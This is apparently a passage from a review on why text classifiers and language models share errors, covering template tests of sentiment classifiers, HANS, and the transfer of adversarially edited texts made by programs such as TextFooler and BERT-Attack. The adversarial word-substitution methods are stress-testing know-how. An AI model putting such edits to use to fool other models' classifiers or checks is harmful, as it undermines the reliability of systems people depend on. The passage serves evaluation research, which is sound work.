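*SYNTHEVAL* (2024) describes a study that formed hypotheses from errors, created new sentences from those hypotheses, and tested two classifiers on all of the new sentences. The first, DistilBERT fine-tuned on SST-2, scored 91.0% on SST-2's validation set. The second, RoBERTa-large fine-tuned on 15 sentiment datasets, scored 92.4% on the same set.

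The researchers first needed sentences that the classifiers might get wrong. They took five words from each of 100,000 sentences in IMDB's training reviews and had the language model Llama 2 7B continue the text. These new sentences had no gold labels, so the researchers used Llama 2 as a *reference model*. They gave it four solved examples and had it classify the same sentences. For each classifier, they then computed

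disagreement = | classifier's probability for its chosen label − Llama 2's probability for that label |.

People examined the 10,000 sentences on which Llama 2 and the classifier disagreed most. Llama 2 scored only 93.0% on SST-2 itself, so a disagreement showed people where to look but didn't prove that the classifier was wrong. They searched for frequent phrases, such as "was blown away", and for errors that seemed to have something in common. They then wrote down why the classifier might be failing and turned these hypotheses into 12 patterns with known labels.

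A program filled the templates from word lists. The sentence counts correspond to 83 nouns, 17 negative adjectives, 36 positive adjectives and 9 ways of withdrawing an opinion. For example, 83 × 17 × 9 = 12,699 sentences withdraw a criticism. The sentences were chosen without using either classifier's answers, so the two classifiers' accuracies on each template can be compared. The table gives percentage accuracy for most templates.

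| Example | Gold label | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| This book is not awful. | Positive | 99.79 | 100.00 |
| I don't think this book is awful. | Positive | 46.92 | 70.52 |
| It isn't true that this book isn't nice. | Positive | 0.00 | 76.87 |
| I can't find anything awful to say about this book. | Positive | 5.95 | 91.50 |
| I thought this book was awful. I was wrong. | Positive | 2.78 | 10.17 |
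| I thought this book was nice. I was wrong. | Negative | 44.84 | 57.29 |
| I was wrong. I thought this book was awful. | Positive | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| I was wrong. I thought this book was nice. | Negative | 6.03 | 10.86 |
| There can't be any better book than this one. | Positive | 0.00 | 100.00 |
| I was blown away by this book. | Positive | 0.00 | 98.80 |
| This book is a perfect little atrocity. | Negative | 0.00 | 0.00 |

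Both classifiers do badly on retracted opinions. On examples like "I thought this book was awful. I was wrong", DistilBERT is right 2.78% of the time and RoBERTa 10.17%. On withdrawn praise they score 44.84% and 57.29%, which is better but still close to guessing, though the researchers call both classifiers highly accurate here. They may do better on withdrawn praise because *wrong* is a negative word and the correct answer is *negative*. The researchers suggest instead that film critics may withdraw praise more often than criticism, so the training data would contain more examples of it.

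When "I was wrong" comes first, both classifiers return the old opinion in about 90% of cases or more, whether it was praise or criticism. The word *wrong* can't explain these errors. These results are good evidence that the classifiers share the weakness, at least on sentences like these.

Doubtful labels can't explain all of these failures either. *Positive* is a debatable label for withdrawn criticism, but both classifiers also often fail on withdrawn praise, where *negative* is a safer label.

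The templates don't include matched controls, such as "I thought this book was awful. I was right." The result for "This book is not awful" only partly makes up for this. It shows that the classifiers recognise the adjectives and can handle a simple negation, but it doesn't show how they handle two short sentences about a past opinion.

Counting the items that both classifiers fail would not help much either. On sentences with withdrawn criticism followed by "I was wrong", DistilBERT fails 97.22% and RoBERTa 89.83%. At those rates, both must fail on at least 87.05% of the sentences, and they would both fail on 87.3% if their errors were unrelated. Overlap is informative only when both classifiers get a fair number of items right.

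The thousands of sentences also come from very few frames. The examples in the table don't state the new opinion, and the CheckList results suggested that retracted opinions are easier to classify when the sentence does.

DistilBERT misclassifies all 83 sentences of the form "I was blown away by this book," while RoBERTa gets 82 right, so the two classifiers don't share this weakness. The researchers suspected that classifiers take the idiom literally. The 83 sentences differ only in the noun, so they only show how the classifiers handle one phrase. To test the hypothesis more generally, a tester would need other idioms that sound negative but express praise, such as "This cake is to die for."

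RoBERTa-large is much bigger than DistilBERT, comes from a different pretrained model, and was trained on 15 sentiment datasets instead of one. The test can show that only DistilBERT has trouble with "blown away", but not which of these differences is responsible.

The researchers also tested two classifiers that detect toxic comments, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. In one test, each text states that people of some nationality deserve to die, then rejects the statement with a phrase such as "That's wrong!" RoBERTa classifies 11.36% of these texts correctly and DistilBERT 88.07%. DistilBERT is probably right by accident, because it labels almost nine in ten texts *non-toxic* whether or not they include the rejection. When the rejection is missing and the text is plainly toxic, it is right only 12.75% of the time. Without this control, its high score could be mistaken for evidence that it understands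 the rejection.

### Item transfer after small edits

Most research on transfer between text classifiers studies individual texts. A program makes small changes to a text until one model, the source, changes its answer, and researchers then run other models on the edited text. The program keeps only edits that fool the source model, so the results measure how often those particular texts fool the other models.

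Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, tested BERT and two older neural networks on each task with TextFooler, a program that replaces words. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, used BERT to suggest the replacement words. The table shows how often the target models failed, in per cent. The last column gives their failure rates on ordinary test texts, calculated from the accuracies in the two papers.

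| Program and dataset | Edited texts that fooled another model | Ordinary texts |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, IMDB | 9.8–25.1 | 9.1–10.8 |
| BERT-Attack, IMDB | 13–29 | 1.8–10.2 |
| TextFooler, SNLI | 32.3–50.6 | 10.6–15.7 |
| BERT-Attack, MNLI | 40–57 | 13.6–23.8 |

Most of the edited film reviews fooled only the model they were made for. For example, BERT misclassified 9.8% of the reviews that had fooled a convolutional network, barely more than its usual error rate of 9.1%. Edited entailment pairs fooled other models much more often, with error rates from about a third to more than half.

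Part of that difference probably comes from edits that change the correct label, because a target model that then answers correctly is counted as fooled. In human checks of TextFooler's edits, the labels for the edited and original texts agreed for 92% of short film reviews and 85% of SNLI examples. With BERT-Attack, people's accuracy fell from 91% on original IMDB reviews to 85% on edited ones, but from 90% to 70% on MNLI.

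In one of BERT-Attack's examples, the original premise is "Some rooms have balconies", and the second sentence says that all the rooms have them. The gold label is *contradiction*, presumably because *some* suggests *not all*. The program changed *some* to *many*, and the model answered *neutral*. This counts as an error, although many readers would say the edited premise leaves open whether every room has a balcony.

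Changed labels are unlikely to explain all the transfer. On the SNLI pairs made to fool BERT, the two other models failed 26 and 32 percentage points more often than on ordinary pairs. Even if the 15% disagreement in the human check came entirely from changed labels, it would explain only about half of that increase. The case is weaker for MNLI, where people's accuracy fell by 20 points and the target models' failure rates rose by 16 to 43 points.

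On MNLI, transfer was highest between two sizes of BERT. Each failed on more than half of the pairs that had fooled the other, whereas transfer between either one and the older ESIM was about 40%. Jin and colleagues suggest that items made for more accurate models transfer better, but their results don't support this. On both IMDB and SNLI, items made for one of the older networks, not for BERT, fooled the other models most often.

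It is hard to judge such rates without knowing how high they could be. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, therefore trained two copies of each target model from different random starting points. They made texts that fooled one copy and measured how often these fooled the other. They call this the *base transferability rate* and compare other source models with it:

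shortfall = base rate of the target − transfer rate from another source model.

In one example, texts made for model C fool model A 70% of the time and model B 50% of the time. Texts made for a copy of the target model fool A 90% of the time and B 60% of the time. Measured against these base rates, C's texts transfer better to B, where they fall 10 points short, than to A, where they fall 20 points short.

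Yuan and colleagues compared 63 models, changing one feature at a time. They used two programs, PWWS and a genetic algorithm, that replace words with synonyms. The table shows the average shortfall on short film reviews, in percentage points.

| What differs between the source and target models | PWWS | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| How the model splits text into words, parts of words or characters | 28.5 | 4.9 |
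| Type of neural network | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| Word embeddings the model starts with | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| Number of layers | 4.5 | 1.1 |

The order is the same for both programs, but the effects differ greatly in size. With the genetic algorithm, texts made for a different kind of model worked almost as well as texts made for a copy of the target. A transfer rate therefore depends on the method of choosing edits as well as on the two models.

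Transfer can also be much stronger in one direction. On news topics, texts that fooled models from the BERT family fooled the older LSTMs 35.7% of the time, but the rate in the other direction was 19.0%. A tester who finds that one model's failures rarely fool a second model should still test the first model on the second's failures.

The base rate also helps test hypotheses. In the worked example, B fails 50% of the items that A fails. That is only a moderate overlap if a second copy of A fails 90% of them, but if the second copy fails 55%, B's failures overlap with A's almost as much as the second copy's do.

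Yuan and colleagues also turned the edits into replacement rules for new texts. One rule replaces *average* with *mediocre* in positive film reviews. They used six models to find rules for SNLI, then tested the rules on three other entailment models. Between 68% and 74% of the edits fooled these models, although none of the three had been used to choose the rules or the edited texts.

This is closer to hypothesis transfer, because the researchers applied a general rule and didn't choose texts based on the target models' errors. However, the edits could replace up to 30% of the words, and some replacements change the meaning. For example, *mediocre* is more critical than *average*. A tester would need to check the labels and compare the results with those for placebo edits.

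### A parallel from image generation

*Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) applies a similar procedure to programs that generate images from captions. Many of these programs use a text encoder called CLIP to turn the caption into an embedding. If two captions with different meanings have nearly the same embedding, the program will probably draw nearly the same image for both, and at least one image will be wrong.

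The researchers' system, MultiMon, searches SNLI and a collection of photo captions for pairs of sentences that CLIP wrongly treats as similar. It keeps the 150 pairs with the most similar CLIP embeddings among those that a second text encoder treats as clearly different. A language model then describes what kinds of meaning CLIP fails to distinguish in these pairs. Across both collections, GPT-4 found 14 kinds of failure, including negation, numbers, spatial relations and quantifiers such as *few* and *many*.

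GPT-4 then wrote new pairs from each description, such as "a shelf with a few books" and "a shelf with many books". For 12 of the 14 descriptions, at least half of the new pairs had embeddings similar enough to count as failures. GPT-4 came up with only 2 of the 14 descriptions when it wasn't shown any of CLIP's confusions, so most of the hypotheses depended on that evidence.

To find out whether the failures also appeared in generated images, the researchers tested 100 of the new pairs on four image generators, choosing one generator at random for each pair. For comparison, they tested 100 pairs that the same procedure had produced from random pairs of captions. Two of the researchers judged the images without knowing which set the captions came from. A pair counted as a failure if at least one of its two images didn't match its caption.

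The generators failed on 80.0% of MultiMon's pairs and 20.5% of the comparison pairs. If the pairs are independent, the 59.5-point gap has a standard error of about 6 points, so it is far too large to be due to chance. The comparison pairs are controls, though they are less closely matched than sentences that differ in one feature. They show that the generators didn't fail simply because a language model had written the captions.

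This is a strong example of failures described in words carrying over to new inputs, but the generators are not independent of the encoder. The researchers believe all the generators use CLIP to encode captions, so CLIP's errors could affect them all. Two classifiers built on the same pretrained model could likewise share a weakness.

Tong and colleagues therefore also tested two generators with other encoders. DeepFloyd, which uses the T5 encoder, failed on 70.8% of the captions, and DALL-E 3, which uses an undisclosed encoder, failed on 69.3%. But the researchers used only 27 captions, all from figures in an earlier version of their paper, where most of them illustrated failures. The results are evidence of item transfer, and the rates are probably higher than they would be on unselected captions. With so few captions, each rate could also be off by about 17 points.

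The researchers then repeated the whole search with T5 and found eight kinds of failure. They describe two of these, ambiguous pronouns and differences in time, as unique to T5. Differences in time also appear in their list for CLIP, so only the pronoun failure is clearly new. They would have missed it if they had tested T5 only on CLIP's failures.

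## Why classifiers share some weaknesses and not others

Suppose two sentiment classifiers both label sentences by an opinion the writer has withdrawn, and they do so on new test sentences with correct labels. The tester knows that the classifiers share the weakness but not why, and the right fix depends on the cause. Switching to another pretrained model may not help if the problem comes from the training reviews, and adding more reviews of the same kind may not help if it comes from the pretrained model.

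| Explanation | What it predicts | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data | The weakness disappears when the same model trains on other data | One pretrained model, two training sets |
| Same pretrained component | The weakness remains when the training data change, but not when the pretrained model does | Two pretrained models with the same design, one training set |
| Similar architecture | Models of one design have the weakness whatever text they learned from | Two designs, with the same pretraining text and training set |
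| Hard or ambiguous task | Unrelated models fail too, and people hesitate or disagree | People and unrelated models on the same test and control items |
| Faulty test items | The joint failures disappear when people correct the items | The same classifiers before and after the corrections |

Each comparison has to change only one factor, which published results seldom allow. For example, the two sentiment classifiers in *SYNTHEVAL* differ in size, pretraining and training data.

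The four classifiers in the first HANS study had very different designs, but all of them relied on word overlap. All four had trained on MNLI, so their training data explain the shared weakness better than their architectures do. The data can't be the whole explanation, though, because the RoBERTa classifier in *UNMASK* also trained on MNLI and got 80.5% of the non-entailed overlap pairs right. RoBERTa's architecture is nearly the same as BERT's, and the main difference is that RoBERTa was pretrained for longer on more text.

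### One hundred runs of BERT

Chance can also make two classifiers differ. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on the same MNLI examples 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the output layer.

On ordinary MNLI pairs, all 100 classifiers scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The table shows their percentage accuracy on the HANS pairs where the words overlap but the premise doesn't entail the second sentence.

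| Example | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators. | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. → The doctors saw the manager. | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. → The banker called the tourists. | 9 | 33 | 67 |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. → The presidents saw the tourists. | 12 | 45 | 72 |
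| The senators were helped by the managers. → The senators helped the managers. | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| All five types | 5 | 28 | 55 |

All 100 classifiers fail on passives. When the subject and object are simply swapped, at least one classifier gets every pair wrong and another gets two thirds right, although their MNLI scores are almost equal. The first HANS study reported 16% accuracy on the overlap pairs from a single training run of BERT, but another run with the same procedure could have given 5% or 55%.

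Results from one training run can show how that particular classifier behaves, which is what a firm that downloaded it needs to know. But they can't support a general claim about BERT, or about the difference between BERT and another model. The standard deviation between runs was 12 points on the overlap pairs, so the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 12 × √2, or about 17 points. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, two runs of the same recipe will be more than 20 points apart about one time in four.

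A tester who trains one BERT and one RoBERTa and finds a 20-point difference between them can't tell whether it comes from pretraining or chance. With five training runs, a tester can estimate a model's average to within about 15 points at 95% confidence, and with ten runs, to within about 9.

Some of the variation between runs comes from the limited size of the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of BERT-base and BERT-large on the paraphrase dataset MRPC. BERT-base's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but the paper estimates that only 0.21 would remain with an unlimited test set. For BERT-large, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. A large enough test set would therefore remove most of the variation for BERT-base but little of it for BERT-large, whose runs differ in actual quality.

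McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different solutions fit MNLI equally well, and that small accidents of training determine which one BERT reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later evidence from Juneja and colleagues, who grouped the same 100 classifiers by whether one set of weights can be changed gradually into another without performing badly on the training task along the way. These groups were nearly the same as those based on accuracy on the overlap pairs. The classifiers that rely on overlap and those that rely on it less therefore seem to be separate solutions to MNLI.

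The runs shared more errors on MNLI itself. All 100 got the same 526 of the 9,815 development pairs wrong, which is about a third of each run's errors. Some of these pairs seem to have the wrong gold label. In one, the premise says that 58 percent of a hospital company's beds lie empty, and the second sentence attributes the figure to a report that the premise doesn't mention, but the label is *entailment*. Another pair requires knowing that nodding isn't shaking one's head. A third has heavy word overlap but swaps the names of two horses. So even runs with the same data, pretrained weights and architecture make the same errors for several reasons.

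A tester can check whether joint failures reflect a common weakness by sorting them by the kind of mistake. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) does this for visual puzzles. On puzzles that five or more models failed, a median of 80% of the failing models made the same kind of mistake, such as missing a decisive visual cue. Matching mistakes are better evidence of a common weakness than a count of joint failures, but they don't show what in the models' training produced them.

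### Adding the missing training examples

If a gap in the training data causes a weakness, filling the gap should remove it. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) used this idea to compare two explanations of BERT's errors on HANS. One is *representational inadequacy*, meaning that pretraining never gave BERT the grammatical information it needs. The other is a *missed connection*, meaning that BERT has the information but doesn't use it for entailment, because so few MNLI pairs require it.

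The two explanations predict different results. If BERT has only missed a connection, training on a few examples of one construction should also improve its answers on others. If it lacks the grammar, it will need many examples of each construction, and what it learns from one will hardly help with the rest.

The most successful new examples came from swapping the subject and object of an MNLI sentence. "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became the premise, and "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" became the second sentence, with the label *neutral*. The researchers added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MNLI's training set, trained BERT 15 times for each number of pairs, and compared the results with the 100 earlier runs. The table gives average accuracy on HANS as a percentage.

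| HANS pairs | Correct answer | MNLI only | 101 added | 405 added | 1,215 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | Not entailment | 19 | 53 | 100 | 100 |
| Prepositional phrases | Not entailment | 41 | 61 | 81 | 89 |
| Relative clauses | Not entailment | 33 | 53 | 77 | 83 |
| Passives | Not entailment | 1 | 4 | 29 | 13 |
| Passives | Entailment | 100 | 99 | 67 | 67 |
| All overlap pairs | Not entailment | 28 | 46 | 71 | 73 |
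| All overlap pairs | Entailment | 96 | 93 | 77 | 77 |

Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. The 405 pairs are about 0.1% of the training set, but they also improved BERT's answers on relative clauses and prepositional phrases, which they weren't designed to teach. This favours the missed-connection explanation for those constructions. Control pairs with shuffled words and random labels brought no improvement, so simply adding strange sentences doesn't explain the result.

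Part of the gain comes from BERT answering *entailment* less often, since its accuracy on the entailed overlap pairs fell by 19 points. Accuracy averaged over the entailed and non-entailed overlap pairs still rose from 62% to 75%, so BERT also got better at telling them apart. Accuracy over all of HANS rose only from 57% to 62%, because accuracy on the pairs for the other two heuristics improved much less.

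BERT became worse at passives. With 1,215 added pairs, it labeled as *entailment* 87% of the passive pairs where that label is wrong and only 67% of those where it is right. The nouns stay in the same order in pairs where the label is wrong, as in "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers", and are reversed in pairs where it is right. BERT may have partly learned a new shortcut, labeling a pair *non-entailment* whenever the second sentence reverses the nouns. But it must have learned more than that, because its accuracy also rose from 45% to 81% on pairs such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists", where the order stays the same.

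### What a repair proves about the cause

The experiment shows that different training data could have prevented much of the weakness. It is also good evidence that BERT's pretrained weights already encode the distinction between subject and object, since BERT could hardly have learned so much grammar from a few hundred examples alone.

But a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. Changing the training data raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs from 28% to 73%, while replacing BERT with RoBERTa gave 80.5% without any added examples. The figures come from different studies, but they suggest that the weakness needs both a training set with few examples where the shortcut fails and a pretrained model that easily learns the shortcut.

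A failed repair is harder to interpret. Min and colleagues suggest that pretraining may not have prepared BERT for passives, but the new examples may also have been too few or of the wrong kind. The lack of passives in the successful set doesn't fully explain the failure, because accuracy on the non-entailed passives was 1% even with 1,215 pairs made from passive sentences.

Some repairs change the method of training instead. In one *UNMASK* experiment, a second model learned the shortcuts to make BERT less likely to learn them. BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs rose from 9.5% to 54.3%, but with a standard deviation of 18.9 points across three runs. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama and Qwen models on a small part of MNLI with a rule for the task stated in words. This improved their HANS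 scores, mainly on the non-entailed pairs. Neither repair requires new examples, so neither shows that a lack of examples caused the weakness.

To find out whether two classifiers fail for the same reason, a tester can try the same repair on both. For retracted opinions, the tester could add 400 sentences to the training data in which writers withdraw an opinion and, in separate runs, 400 in which they keep one. The first set should reduce the accuracy gap between test items and control items more than the second. If it closes the gap in one classifier but not the other, the two probably fail for different reasons. The test items need wordings that the added sentences don't use, and the classifier has to stay accurate on the controls. Otherwise it may just have learned to reverse every opinion that follows "I used to think".

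### Shared errors across hundreds of language models

Testers can't usually retrain a large language model, but they can compare the errors of many existing ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* covers 349 models that answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions for a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 that answered 14,042 for HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford. A third dataset has 20 models rating how well résumés fit job descriptions. For the questions, the measure is

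agreement when both are wrong = questions with the same wrong answer from both / questions both get wrong.

When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong answers, so models that guessed among them would agree a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for guessing. One Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between them.

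The researchers then estimated how agreement between two models depends on what the models have in common. The table gives the difference in percentage points. The last row combines the separate estimates for each model's accuracy and for the two together.

| What the two models have in common | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | – |
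| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

Choosing a target model from another developer therefore gives only limited protection against shared errors, especially if both models are good. The estimates don't isolate causes, because models with the same base architecture often share training data too.

Faulty answer keys could produce some of the accuracy effect. Consider two models answering four-option questions, where the key is wrong for 3% of questions and the models make independent errors spread evenly over the wrong options. If both models have a true accuracy of 60%, they will give the same answer on 36% of the questions where the key marks both wrong. This rises to 50% at 80% true accuracy and 89% at 95%. Good models share few real errors, so most of their apparent shared errors are right answers that a faulty key marks wrong. The researchers mention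 a related problem, that accurate models may prefer wrong answers that are nearly right.

How often two classifiers give the same wrong answer is uninformative for sentiment classifiers with two labels, because they always agree when both are wrong. An entailment classifier with three labels has two possible wrong answers, so chance agreement is 50% if errors are evenly split between them, but often they aren't. If two classifiers each answer *entailment* in 90% of their joint errors, they will agree in 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of those errors even if their choices are otherwise unrelated. That shared preference may be the very weakness the tester is looking for, so subtracting it as chance agreement would hide the weakness. Matched control items are a better comparison.

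### Counting the errors that only one model makes

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, use a measure that still works with two labels. Each model answers every question five times, and the researchers compare each answer from one model with each answer from the other:

CWA = answer pairs with the same wrong answer / answer pairs with at least one wrong answer.

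CWA stands for correlated wrong-answer agreement. If the models are wrong at rates *p* and *q*, its expected value by chance is

expected CWA = *pq* / (*p* + *q* − *pq*) × *h*,

where *h* is how often two wrong answers from other models to the same question agree, averaged over questions. The final score is

κ = (CWA − expected CWA) / (1 − expected CWA),

which is zero when the models share no more errors than chance predicts.

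With two labels, *h* is always 1. In the earlier example, classifier A fails on 60% of the test items, B on 35% and both on 30%. At least one fails on 65%, so CWA is 30/65, or 0.46. The expected CWA is 0.28, and κ is 0.25. At these failure rates, κ couldn't be higher than 0.42, because B fails on too few items to match all of A's failures.

But *h* also accounts for questions where many models give the same answer marked wrong, either because it is especially tempting or because the answer key is faulty. With only two labels, that correction disappears. The two classifiers in the earlier example with 2% independent errors and 6% wrong labels would have a κ of 0.58, more than twice the value for A and B. A tester therefore has to check the labels before calculating κ.

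Tieman and Markou applied the measure to 38 models and ten benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and science. They wanted to know whether models that write differently also make different errors. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then measured how much better a program compressed two models' responses together than separately. Texts that share more patterns compress better together. They corrected the compression result for the mix of characters in the texts.

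Pairs of models whose writing differed more shared fewer errors. The average κ was 0.167 for the fifth of pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for the fifth with the least similar. After controlling for accuracy and similarity in meaning, the rank correlation between difference in writing and κ was −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but its interval excluded zero on only four.

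The relationship is too weak to show that two particular models will fail independently. Its cause is also unclear, since shared training text could lead two models to write in similar ways and make similar errors. The relationship may still help a tester choose target models when their makers publish little about how they built them.

### Do current large models still have such weaknesses?

GPT-4o's HANS scores showed that BERT's failure rates don't carry over to newer models, but even recent reviews can be outdated. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) concludes that language models are still much worse than people at entailment across different subjects, but the results it cites come from BERT, RoBERTa and Llama 2.

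Newer tests do find shared weaknesses on other tasks. In *Caliper* (2026), researchers replaced familiar nouns in questions about causes and imagined events. All nine frontier models lost accuracy on two benchmarks, by an average of 29.6 points on the first and 18.0 on the second. The larger models had scored between 90% and 96% on the first benchmark with the original nouns. Some of the loss may be legitimate, because a noun can carry knowledge that the question requires.

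Negation also remains a problem in some models. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that most of the models it tested were nearly perfect on affirmative prompts, but all of them did significantly worse on negated ones. A second measure showed that negation did affect the models internally, but often didn't change their final answers. This resembles the BERT case, where the classifier had information it didn't use.

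The best current models fail less often, but they are not always consistent. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, the average fell to 85.8%.

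As with contrast sets, some of that fall is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The researchers also built each group from a question that at least one of five earlier models had failed, so the questions aren't a random sample of easy ones. 73% of the wrong answers were due to errors in visual perception, which plays no part in classifying sentences. The exam is good evidence that a model with high accuracy can still answer unreliably, but weak evidence about sentiment or entailment.

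Testers can use its method of running each item several times. Suppose one prompted classifier has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any retracted opinion each time it runs, and another always fails on the same tenth of the items. Both have a failure rate of 10%, but only the second has trouble with particular sentences. If a tester runs each item five times, the first classifier will fail all five on about one item in 100,000, and the second on one in ten. The tester can then compare the items the second classifier always fails with those it gets right, write a narrower failure hypothesis, and test it on other models.
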